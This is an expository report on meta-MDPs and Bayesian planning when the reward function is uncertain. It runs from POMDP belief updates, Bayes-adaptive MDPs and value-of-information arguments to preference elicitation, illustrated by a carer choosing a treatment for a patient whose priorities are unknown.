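# Meta-MDPs for uncertainty about the reward function in sequential decisions

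## What is a meta-MDP over rewards?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. In each state, an agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, where it chooses again. The model is standard in operations research and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Usually the modeller writes down the reward function, the rule that gives a number to each outcome, before planning starts. A meta-MDP over rewards is meant for cases where nobody can do that with confidence. Its state has a second component, which records what the agent believes about the right reward function, which values a person currently holds, or how far someone has got in thinking about what to value. Learning what outcomes are worth is then a change of state within the model, just as a robot changing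 rooms or a patient recovering is.

### The ordinary MDP and its partially observable cousin

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function P(s' | s, a) gives the probability of ending in state s' after action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. Both depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones, which is the Markov property. In the paper's running example, a robot in a large office building tries to roll to the next intersection but sometimes stays put or overshoots, and P gives the probability of each outcome.

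A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it can expect to bring, counting later ones for less:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | s₀ = s, π ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted as the probability, at each step, that the process continues. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

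The best achievable value, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. There is one such equation per state. Solving them together and choosing the action that achieves the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. R appears in every equation, so an error in R can make the resulting policy suboptimal even when P is exactly right.

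In an MDP the agent may be unsure what its action will do, but it always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops the second assumption. After each action the agent receives only an observation o, with probability O(o | s', a), and the office robot may mistake a corridor for a corner. It therefore keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

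b'(s') = O(o | s', a) Σ_s P(s' | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The robot can observe only whether it is at the goal. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of the other three cells, and a move succeeds nine times in ten. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot can infer that it is probably in the fourth cell without ever having seen the goal.

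The belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the sequence of belief states has the Markov property. A modeller can therefore turn a POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are probability distributions. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the reward of an action in this MDP as its average over the states the agent might be in, Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). The new state space is much larger, and even the four-cell corridor now has a continuum of states.

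### Doubt about effects and doubt about worth

Suppose a carer has to choose between two treatments for a patient. The first restores movement but leaves most of the pain. The second removes the pain but leaves the patient largely in bed. The carer knows how often each treatment works and what its side effects are, but not whether this patient cares more about mobility or freedom from pain. In the symbols above, the carer knows P but not R. A larger clinical trial would give a more precise estimate of P but wouldn't help the carer decide.

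Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, make the same distinction. In many fields the dynamics are fairly stable, and researchers can learn them from records of past transitions. Rewards vary from user to user, and no one can observe them directly except in a few settings with simple, objective measures of performance. Asking users is also difficult, because people struggle to put exact numbers on their preferences and may confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other states. A patient who says "I want to walk" may value walking itself, or may want to walk so that she can get to her daughter's house.

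A modeller can nevertheless treat both kinds of doubt with the same mathematics by putting the unknown in a hidden part of the state. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) do this in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* with what they call a meta-POMDP, where the reward depends on something the agent cannot see. Their examples are a physician who does not know which illness a patient has and a household robot that does not know what its user wants. The two cases differ in where the evidence comes from. A laboratory can often test for an illness, but the robot has to infer the user's wishes from the user's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how wishes produce behaviour.

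### A name with several uses

The term "meta-MDP" has no settled meaning. In metareasoning, the study of how to spend limited thinking time, it refers to an MDP whose actions are computations. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives a standard version, in which one action stops the thinking and commits to a choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the name "metalevel MDP" for the same idea, with beliefs as the states.

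Garcia and Thomas (2019), in *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "meta-MDP" differently. Their meta-MDP is the problem faced by an advisor that learns, over many related tasks, which actions an agent should try when it explores. One episode for the advisor is the agent's whole lifetime. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, warn against confusing such meta-learning, which is about acquiring knowledge across tasks, with metareasoning, which is about effort within a task.

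*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses a meta-MDP to describe an agent that chooses its own goals. The use closest to the carer's problem is planning over beliefs about rewards, which is seldom called a meta-MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* covers this kind of planning under "belief state MDPs".

Each of these includes in the state something that normally belongs to the decision-maker (a belief, a goal, a memory, a half-finished calculation). In this report, a meta-MDP is any MDP whose state combines a physical state s with a meta-state m, where m is the part that concerns value.

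### The general form

One step of such a process goes like this. The agent is in (s, m) and takes action a. The physical state moves to s' with probability P(s' | s, a). An observation o arrives, which might be a remark by the patient or the result of a bit of reasoning. Then the meta-state moves to m' with probability P(m' | m, s, a, s', o), the meta-level transition. Put together:

P(s', m' | s, m, a) = P(s' | s, a) Σ_o P(o | s, m, a, s') P(m' | m, s, a, s', o)

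The reward can now depend on the meta-state as well, and the Bellman equation keeps its shape:

V(s, m) = max_a [ R(s, m, a) + γ Σ_s',m' P(s', m' | s, m, a) V(s', m') ]

The first factor omits m, which assumes that the physical transition does not depend on it. This seems harmless when m stands for the carer's beliefs, since an opinion about what the patient wants does not alter what a drug does. It is less safe when m stands for the patient's own values. A patient who wants above all to walk again may do her exercises more faithfully, in which case her recovery depends on what she values and the physical transition needs m as a further argument.

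Everything else turns on what m is, and there are three readings.

**A belief about a fixed reward.** Here m is a belief b, a probability distribution over reward hypotheses. Each hypothesis θ is one candidate for the correct reward function, R_θ. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) models reward uncertainty as a distribution over reward functions or, equivalently, over their parameters. If the agent maximises expected reward, the reward of an action is the average Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a). The true θ stays fixed while the belief changes. Given an observation, Bayes' rule produces exactly one new belief, so the meta-level transition probability is 1 for that belief and 0 for all others. The only randomness is in the observation o, which has probability Σ_θ b(θ) P(o | θ, s, a, s'). The modeller has to supply the observation model, P(o | θ, s, a, s').

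The variable m can be read as what the agent or the person cares about now, rather than as an estimate of something else. In Gershman's model m = (g, ω), where g is a goal state that earns a reward of 1 while all other states earn 0, and ω is the agent's internal condition, on which the choice of goal depends. Values can then change without anyone learning anything new. Gershman's example is the decision to have a baby, which can radically alter what a person finds rewarding. Bayes' rule can't supply the probabilities for such a transition, since there is no hypothesis for evidence to support. They have to come from a theory of how people or other agents change.

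In a stage of deliberation, m records how much thinking has happened and what it produced. In Hay and colleagues' model, the state is the list of results so far, each further computation subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward, and stopping yields the expected utility of the option that looks best at that point. The transition probability is the chance of the next result given the earlier ones. In their simplest case, the computations are simulations that succeed or fail at an unknown rate, and every rate is equally likely at first. After three successes in four runs, the next run succeeds with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. This is easy to calculate because the model includes an exact relation between simulations and the truth. The corresponding rule is much less obvious for a person considering whether mobility matters more than comfort.

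One model can combine these readings. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) defines a state made up of the environment, a belief about transitions and rewards, and a "planning-belief" that records how far the agent has planned ahead. Computational actions change only the planning-belief, while physical actions change the world and what the agent knows about it.

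The modeller's choice of reading affects what the carer should infer from what the patient says. Suppose she says one morning that the pain no longer bothers her much. On the first reading, her remark is evidence about what she wanted all along, and it should make the carer doubt earlier guesses. On the second, her values have changed, and the earlier guesses may have been right when the carer made them. On the third, she has thought it over and reached a conclusion that more thought could undo.

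### Rewriting it as an ordinary MDP

Gershman notes that any meta-MDP can be expressed as an ordinary, or "flat", MDP with a larger state space. The flat MDP treats each pair x = (s, m) as a single state, with the combined probability above as its transition function and R(s, m, a) as its reward function. Modellers have long done this with hunger, which seems to belong to the agent, by redrawing the boundary between agent and environment so that hunger is part of the environment.

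Garcia and Thomas do this rewriting in full for their advisor. Their enlarged state contains the current state of the task, the episode number, the task itself and the agent's memory. The transition function has three cases. Within an episode, the environment responds to the advisor's action with probability ε and to the agent's action otherwise. When an episode ends, the task restarts and the memory carries over. When a lifetime ends, a new task arrives and the memory resets. This lets them train the advisor with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

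The one requirement is that the next state depend only on the current state and the action. This rules out very little because, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes, one can always restore the Markov property by including the relevant past in the state. If the patient's next change in preferences depends on an operation she had last year, we include the operation in m.

So the second level adds convenience. Gershman points out that once the agent has settled on a goal, it can plan in a much smaller space. With 100 physical states and 50 possible goals, the flat model has at least 5,000 states, while an agent with a fixed goal plans over 100. But such an agent may pursue a poor goal for too long, as people do. The flat and layered models describe the same problem, and nearly any account of how values are learned or altered will fit the form, so fitting it is no argument for an account. An account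 makes its substantive claims in the transition probabilities it specifies.

In the carer's case, the best action can depend on how reliable the modeller assumes the patient's answer would be. A third action, asking the patient, would take a little time. Two modellers agree about the states, the treatments and the reward hypotheses, but one thinks the patient's answer will match her real preference nine times in ten, and the other thinks she will say whatever she believes the carer wants to hear. If a reliable answer could change the choice of treatment and is worth the delay, asking is optimal in the first model and treating at once is optimal in the second. The definition of an MDP doesn't determine which modeller is right. Garcia and Thomas could leave their agent's learning rule unspecified because they could run the agent through many simulated lifetimes and let the advisor learn from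 the results. The carer has only one patient, so the carer has to estimate the reliability of her answer some other way.

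## How does an agent plan when it does not know which reward function is right?

Suppose the patient's priorities are fixed, whatever the carer does, but the carer doesn't know what they are. The meta-state is then the carer's belief b over the reward hypotheses. Once the modeller has chosen a prior and an observation model, Bayes' rule determines how b changes.

### Updating the belief and planning with it

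Before acting, the carer gives hypothesis θ the probability b(θ). The probability that θ is true, that action a then leads to state s', and that observation o arrives is

b(θ) P(s' | s, a) P(o | θ, s, a, s')

To get the new belief, we divide this by its sum over all hypotheses. The factor P(s' | s, a) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

b_o(θ) = b(θ) P(o | θ, s, a, s') / Σ_θ' b(θ') P(o | θ', s, a, s')

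where b_o is the belief after observing o. The factor cancels because the physical transition probabilities are known and are the same under every hypothesis, so only o can shift the belief.

The Bellman equation over pairs (s, b) is

V(s, b) = max_a [ Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) Σ_o P(o | b, s, a, s') V(s', b_o) ]

Here P(o | b, s, a, s') is the denominator in the update above.

The first term in the brackets is the expected reward. The carer can plan with this average, even though a treatment's actual reward depends on which hypothesis is true, because the carer aims to maximise the expected total reward. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, each taken with the belief held at that time. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove a more general version in which the transition probabilities may also be unknown. They show that the expected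 return in the process over beliefs equals the return the agent would earn in each possible MDP, averaged over the prior.

The second term contains the beliefs the agent may come to hold. An action that provides only information can be the best one, even though the equation has no separate reward for information. A better-informed agent can make better choices later, and V(s', b_o) already includes the value of those choices.

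### From information patterns to the Bayes-adaptive MDP

This construction dates from the 1950s. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, ranked decision processes by how much the controller knows. At level zero, the result of every decision is certain. At level one, results are random with known probabilities, and at level two, the probabilities are unknown. For level-two processes, they combined the physical state with an "information pattern", the controller's current probability distribution, and wrote a recurrence over both.

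A value function that takes a whole distribution as its argument is awkward to compute, so they looked for cases where a few numbers could replace the distribution. In their example, a random disturbance equals 1 with unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Given a prior, the controller only needs to remember how many ones and zeros have occurred.

Bellman and Kalaba list ignorance of "the over-all purpose of the process" among the typical difficulties, and they end by noting that the criterion function might also be uncertain. However, they treat that function as known in their equations.

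Silver's 1963 MIT thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, covers unknown transitions in its first part and unknown rewards in its second. Silver found unknown rewards "easier to handle in most respects". Rewards add up along a path, while transition probabilities multiply. A step that either always succeeds or never does, with even odds, succeeds twice in a row with probability 1/2, whereas a step with a known success rate of 1/2 does so with probability 1/4. Replacing an unknown transition probability with its average therefore changes the problem. Replacing an unknown reward with its average does no harm, provided the agent will get no more evidence about it.

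In one of Silver's examples, a vendor named Joe can run a concession stand at five games of the Boston Bruins, an ice hockey team. He expects to take in $156.40 a game, less than his costs of $161, so he would turn the offer down and earn nothing. A friend who once ran a similar stand will reveal, for a fee, the outcome and revenue of one game. High enough revenue would raise Joe's estimates and make him accept. For instance, if the game was a tie following another tie, revenue above $205 would be enough. Averaging over everything the friend might report, Silver values the information at $9.25, so Joe should pay any fee below that.

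Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) began as an MIT thesis. Kurano's *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter* (1972) credits Martin and others with the Bayesian analysis of such processes. They are now called Bayes-adaptive MDPs, a name that appears in the subtitle of *Optimal learning* (2002), Duff's doctoral thesis on computing solutions. An earlier paper by Duff and Barto, *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, calls the general problem intractable. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, so practical programs approximate them.

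In Lidayan and colleagues' version, the state is the physical state together with the whole history of states, actions and rewards, from which the agent can compute its belief. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed and has to decide whether a neighbouring bush is worth the trip. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food source, but one time in ten the bush is better. From the caterpillar's point of view, the reward for its first bite of the bush is random, with two possible values. After that bite it knows which world it is in, and nothing is random any more. If it discounts the future steeply enough, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay and eat the weed.

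The model is still in use. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) applies it to tasks such as reaching a target or staying safe, and calls the pair (s, b) a hyper-state.

The carer's problem is simpler than the usual Bayes-adaptive MDP because the transition probabilities P are known, so the belief has to cover only rewards. But it is also harder, because the carer sees no reward after giving a treatment, unlike the caterpillar tasting a leaf or the vendor counting his takings. The usual model treats the reward the agent has just received as evidence. The carer's evidence has to come from some other observation, such as what a relative says.

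### Should the carer ask the relative?

Let A be the hypothesis that the patient mainly wants mobility and B the hypothesis that she mainly wants relief from pain. Treatment x restores movement and is worth 10 under A and 0 under B. Treatment y removes the pain and is worth 0 under A and 10 under B. We assume that both tens stand for the same amount of good. The carer starts with the belief b(A) = 0.6.

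A relative who knows the patient can say which she would prefer. Whichever hypothesis is true, the relative is right 80% of the time, a figure that I take as given here and that a real carer would have to find out somehow. Asking costs 1.5 in delay and trouble, and there is no discounting. Either treatment ends the process. Writing b for b(A), the Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = max { 10b, 10(1 − b), −1.5 + Σ_o P(o | b) V(b_o) }

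for giving x, giving y and asking. If the carer acts now, x is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and y is worth 4, so acting now is worth 6.

If the carer asks, the answer "A" can come about in two ways. Either A is true and the relative is right, or B is true and the relative is wrong:

P("A") = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

The answer "A" has probability 0.56. The probability of getting this answer when A is true is 0.48, so the new belief in A is 0.48/0.56 = 0.857. The answer "B" has probability 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 and gives a belief in A of 0.12/0.44 = 0.273.

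| Answer | Probability | New b(A) | Better treatment | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.56 | 0.857 | x | 8.57 |
| "B" | 0.44 | 0.273 | y | 7.27 |

The carer can expect 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8. Subtracting the penalty for asking leaves 6.5, which is more than 6, so the carer should ask.

The value of information before costs is 8 − 6 = 2, which comes from the cases in which the relative's answer changes the treatment. Without asking, the carer gives x. With probability 0.32, the patient wants pain relief and the relative reports this correctly, so the carer switches from the wrong treatment to the right one. With probability 0.12, she wants mobility and the relative gets it wrong, so the carer switches from the right treatment to the wrong one. Asking therefore raises the probability of the right treatment by 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. The right treatment is worth 10 more than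 the wrong one, so the gain is 0.20 × 10 = 2.

Should the carer then ask someone else? Suppose a second relative is just as reliable and makes mistakes independently of the first. After an answer of "A", x is worth 8.57. Even a certain answer could raise this only to 10, a gain of 1.43, which is less than the fee. After "B", y is worth 7.27. A second "B" would lower the belief in A to 0.086 and raise the worth of y to 9.14. An "A" would cancel the first answer and bring the belief back to 0.6, where the best plan is worth 6.5. These outcomes have probabilities 0.636 and 0.364, so asking again is worth

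0.636 × 9.14 + 0.364 × 6.5 − 1.5 = 6.68

which is less than 7.27. A second question doesn't pay after either answer.

With these numbers, the carer's optimal policy is to ask while b(A) is between 0.35 and 0.65, give x when it is higher, and give y when it is lower.

The policy depends on how reliable the relative is. If the relative is right with probability q > 0.6, following the answer gives an expected reward of 10q. Asking reduces the reward by 1.5, so it beats acting at once, which is worth 6, only when q exceeds 0.75. At q = 0.6 the answer is worth nothing, since hearing "B" would only lower the carer's belief to 0.5, and x would still be as good as y. The two modellers who could not settle whether to ask the patient herself were disagreeing about q. If her answers are right nine times in ten, asking her is worth 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. If she merely says what she thinks the carer wants to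 hear, asking her is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.

### Why the carer cannot expect to be persuaded

The carer's belief in A will move to 0.857 or to 0.273. Its average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is

0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6

which is exactly where it started. This always happens. By Bayes' rule, P(o) b_o(θ) = b(θ) P(o | θ), so

Σ_o P(o) b_o(θ) = b(θ) Σ_o P(o | θ) = b(θ)

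because the probabilities of all possible observations under a given hypothesis add up to one. A sequence of random quantities whose expected next value is always the present value is called a martingale, and the beliefs of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule form one. A more reliable relative would spread the possible beliefs further apart without moving their average. At 90% reliability they would be 0.931 and 0.143, with probabilities 0.58 and 0.42, and the average would still be 0.6.

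If the carer expected, on average, to leave the conversation more confident in A, the carer would already have a reason to be more confident in A. A modeller therefore can't write down a meta-level transition in which a carer with 0.6 confidence in A expects reflection or conversation to end at 0.8 on average, and still call the process learning about a fixed fact by Bayes' rule.

The expectation here uses the carer's own probabilities. Someone who already knew that A was true would expect the carer's belief in A to rise, to 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273 = 0.74. Someone who knew that B was true would expect it to fall to 0.39. The carer doesn't know which is true, and weighting the two figures by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 again. So evidence tends to move the carer's belief towards the truth, even though the carer can't predict the direction.

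### Free information

The relative's answer was worth 2 to the carer before the fee. I. J. Good, a British statistician, showed in a 1967 note that its value before the fee could not have been negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which takes only a few lines in the notation used here.

Let R_θ(a) be the worth of action a under hypothesis θ. An agent that sees o before choosing can expect

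Σ_o P(o) max_a Σ_θ b_o(θ) R_θ(a) = Σ_o max_a Σ_θ b(θ) P(o | θ) R_θ(a)

where the right-hand side uses Bayes' rule again. An agent that chooses at once can expect

max_a Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(a) = max_a Σ_o Σ_θ b(θ) P(o | θ) R_θ(a)

because the P(o | θ) sum to one over o. Both right-hand sides add up the same terms. The informed agent may pick a different action for each o, while the uninformed agent has to pick one action for all of them. The informed agent can always make the same choice every time, so it never does worse in expectation. It does strictly better unless some single action is best after every possible observation.

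In the treatment example, always choosing x gives 6, of which 4.8 comes from cases where the relative answers "A" and 1.2 from cases where the relative answers "B". Always choosing y gives 4, with 0.8 from the "A" cases and 3.2 from the "B" cases. Choosing x after "A" and y after "B" gives 4.8 + 3.2 = 8.

The same argument applies to longer plans. An agent that receives extra observations can ignore them and follow the policy it would have followed without them, so they can't lower the value of its best policy. But they may easily be worthless. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television, which can fill an agent's history with new information without increasing its future rewards. The carer might learn a lot about the patient's childhood but nothing that would change the treatment.

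The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why, if a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, we should prefer to bet on a probability that uses more of the evidence. Good answered that we expect to do better if we look at the extra evidence first. L. J. Savage had already proved this result in 1954, and in 1986 Brian Skyrms found an unpublished proof among Frank Ramsey's papers. Torsell adds a closely related argument published in 1931 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who wrote about a photographer deciding whether a trip to the country is worth the risk of rain.

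The theorem has conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a critical note, calls its unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The observation must be free, which the relative's answer is not. Making the observation must not change what the available actions achieve, as it would if the relative went straight to the patient and frightened her out of treatment x. The agent must also update by Bayes' rule and then act on the result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes the requirement that the agent learn something for certain. His version covers an agent who uses Richard Jeffrey's rule to update on uncertain information, such as an answer the carer only half hears.

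The gain is also an expectation based on the agent's own beliefs. If the relative is guessing at random, a carer who follows the answer will give the right treatment half the time, for a true expected value of 5 before the fee, but the carer would still calculate 8. I think this is the theorem's most important limit when the unknown is a reward, because nobody sees afterwards whether the treatment was worth 10 or 0, so the carer may never discover that the relative was guessing.

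### When no evidence can arrive

Now suppose there is no relative, the patient can't speak, and nothing else the carer might observe depends on what she wants. Formally, P(o | θ, s, a, s') is the same for every θ, whatever the agent does. It then cancels from Bayes' rule, b_o equals b, and the belief never moves. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max_a [ R̄(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s', b) ]

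with R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s, a). Since b is now a constant, this is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP whose reward function is R̄. The best policy for the uncertain agent is therefore the best policy for the average reward function, which completes the proof.

A second way to see it starts from a fixed policy π. If no observation depends on θ, then π leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, under every hypothesis. Averaging the value of π over the hypotheses gives its value under the average reward:

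Σ_θ b(θ) V_θ^π(s) = V_R̄^π(s)

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this linearity to show that the policy optimal for the mean reward also minimises Bayesian regret, the expected loss from not knowing the true reward function. The value the agent could earn if it knew that function doesn't depend on its policy π, so minimising the expected loss is equivalent to maximising the average value.

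The step fails when observations depend on θ. A carer who follows the relative's answer tends to give x when A is true and y when B is true. Because the treatment then varies with the hypothesis, the carer gets 8, even though neither treatment alone is worth more than 6.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an encyclopedia article about AI systems with uncertain utility functions, describes a case in which an agent can never learn which utility function is correct. Someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box and then destroys the box with explosives. The correct utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. An agent that sees no way of ever finding out how the coin landed will behave as if its utility function were 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂. The article concludes that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

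This is right for an agent that maximises expected utility. It makes the same choices as an agent that is certain of the averaged reward function, so no one could tell the two apart by watching them. The conclusion depends on maximising expected utility. An agent that cared about how badly things could go under either result might take a sure 4 over a gamble worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so the lost coin would still matter to it.

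In a companion example, Arbital describes an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. Arbital claims that this agent will be motivated to study political history. By Good's theorem, the agent has a reason to do so only if what it learns could change its choice. If the only alternative to cake is worth €5, it should eat the cake in either case. If it could instead have an ice cream worth €9, it should choose the ice cream if Oswald shot Kennedy and the cake if he didn't, so it has a reason to study.

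An agent that maximizes average reward can also choose an action that isn't the best one under any hypothesis. Suppose a third treatment, z, gives some movement and some relief and is worth 7 under either hypothesis. If b(A) = 0.6 and the agent will get no more evidence, x is worth 6 on average and y is worth 4, so z is the best choice, although a carer who knew which hypothesis was true would never pick it.

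Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to infer a distribution over reward functions. One common way to get a single estimate from this distribution is to take its mean (*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a warning that the best policy for the mean reward may be inconsistent with what the demonstrator did. This is a valid objection if the goal is to recover the demonstrator's reward function, but a much weaker one if the goal is to act well for someone whose wishes remain uncertain, because the demonstrator knew those wishes and the agent doesn't.

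The more serious mistake is to use the average when evidence could still arrive. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes a popular shortcut called the mean MDP, in which the agent plans as if its belief will not change, acts, updates the belief and then plans again. Such an agent learns from what it happens to observe, but it ignores the value of learning when it plans. Ma and Lee add a term to the reward that directs the agent towards what it is unsure of. A carer who plans with the mean MDP and can give only x or y expects to lose 1.5 by asking the relative, with the belief still at 0.6 afterwards. The carer therefore gives x straight away and expects 6, although asking the relative in the waiting room first would have raised the expected reward to 6.5.

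## What counts as evidence about a reward function?

The carer in the waiting room could work out whether to ask because the example supplied one number, the relative's 80% reliability. That number specifies the observation model, P(o | θ, s, a, s'). Once the modeller has chosen it, the meta-level transition follows. The probability of moving from belief b to belief b' is the total probability of the observations that turn b into b':

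P(b' | b, s, a, s') = Σ_{o : b_o = b'} Σ_θ b(θ) P(o | θ, s, a, s')

So to say how beliefs about rewards should move, a modeller has to say how likely each remark, choice or experience would be under each reward hypothesis. With two hypotheses, only the ratio of those likelihoods matters:

b_o(A) / b_o(B) = [b(A) / b(B)] × [P(o | A) / P(o | B)]

The relative is four times as likely to answer "A" if A is true (0.8 against 0.2), so this answer raises the odds on A from 1.5 to 6, which is equivalent to the belief of 0.857 found earlier. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not change the odds, however striking it is. The ratio of the two likelihoods has to come from a theory of how a person's wishes produce what the agent sees, because the observation alone does not provide it. A taste, an answer, a demonstration and a shared task each need a different theory.

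### Trying it out

The most direct way to find out what an outcome is worth is to experience it. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, observe that decision theory usually allows people to revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities. They therefore treat a person's utility function as something she can be uncertain about. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, calls the unknown θ her "state of mind" and defines the adaptive utility of a decision as its average utility over the possible values of θ. In this theory, a person's true preferences stay fixed and only her beliefs about them change.

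Houlding's running example is a woman choosing fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and a banana is worth 8 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, or 4.4 on average. For a single lunch, she should buy the apple. If she is planning two lunches, two apples are worth 10. If she starts with a banana, the first lunch is worth 4.4 on average, but she learns whether she likes bananas and can choose the better fruit the next day. The second lunch is then worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2 on average. The total is 10.6, so she should start with the banana. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of early exploration as an investment in information.

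The example assumes that one bite settles the matter. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, in which each wash gives only noisy evidence of a brand's quality. Their model of shoppers who plan ahead and try unfamiliar brands fitted the purchases slightly better than a model of shoppers who maximise immediate utility. This is weak support for the theory, and it covers only a cheap product that people buy repeatedly.

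Houlding also disputes some of Cyert and DeGroot's examples. In one, a woman selling her house receives an offer at her asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. Cyert and DeGroot treat this as learning about her utility. Houlding replies that it can be learning only if receiving the offer is itself informative about her preferences. The buyer would have made the same offer whatever her preferences were, so the offer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her reaction might still be evidence, but the modeller would then need a model of how her reactions depend on her preferences.

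The carer can learn from the patient's experience only through what the patient reports. A week on a painkiller can serve as a trial, but an irreversible operation provides this evidence only after the choice can't be undone.

### Asking

Doctors often use a standard gamble to learn how a patient values an outcome. They describe a health condition and ask whether she would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. If death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1, a patient who refuses the pill at p = 0.7 values the condition above 0.7. The interviewer usually changes p until her answer changes, then starts again with another outcome.

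This takes too long when there are many outcomes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, consider prenatal testing, where the tests raise the risk of miscarriage and more than 70 combinations of test, result and later fertility are possible. They begin with a probability distribution over utility functions, which a clinic can estimate from earlier patients' answers. Their program finds the best strategy under the current distribution, asks the question with the highest value of information, and updates the distribution. It repeats these steps until the expected loss from following its current recommendation falls below a threshold. It may ask about one outcome and then switch to another, because it needs only enough information to choose a strategy.

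Their program calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows that this can go wrong and models the whole interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are questions, each with a cost, and final decisions, which end the process. The Bellman equation is the same as the one for asking the relative, but extended to cover many questions and decisions.

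The treatment example shows that looking only one question ahead can miss the value of asking several. Suppose each relative is right only 60% of the time. One answer is then worth nothing to a carer whose belief starts at 0.6. But two independent answers of "B" lower the belief to 0.4, so the carer should switch to treatment y. This happens with probability 0.24, and switching then gains 2, so the pair of answers is worth 0.48. A carer who values one question at a time therefore asks neither relative.

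Boutilier allows for mistakes by giving each type of question a fixed probability of a false yes and a false no. If every utility between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first and the patient never answers wrongly, her refusal at p = 0.7 raises the probability that her utility exceeds 0.7 from 0.3 to 1. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, the refusal raises it only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79.

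Chajewska and colleagues give reasons to doubt the simplifying assumption that error rates are fixed. People make most of their mistakes near the point where they are indifferent, different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person, and the order in which an interviewer varies p affects the final figure. An accurate observation model would therefore have to account for how the interview is conducted as well as for the patient.

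### Watching someone choose

A person's choices can also be evidence. The usual observation model for them is Boltzmann choice:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q_θ(s, a'))

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if hypothesis θ is correct. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action.

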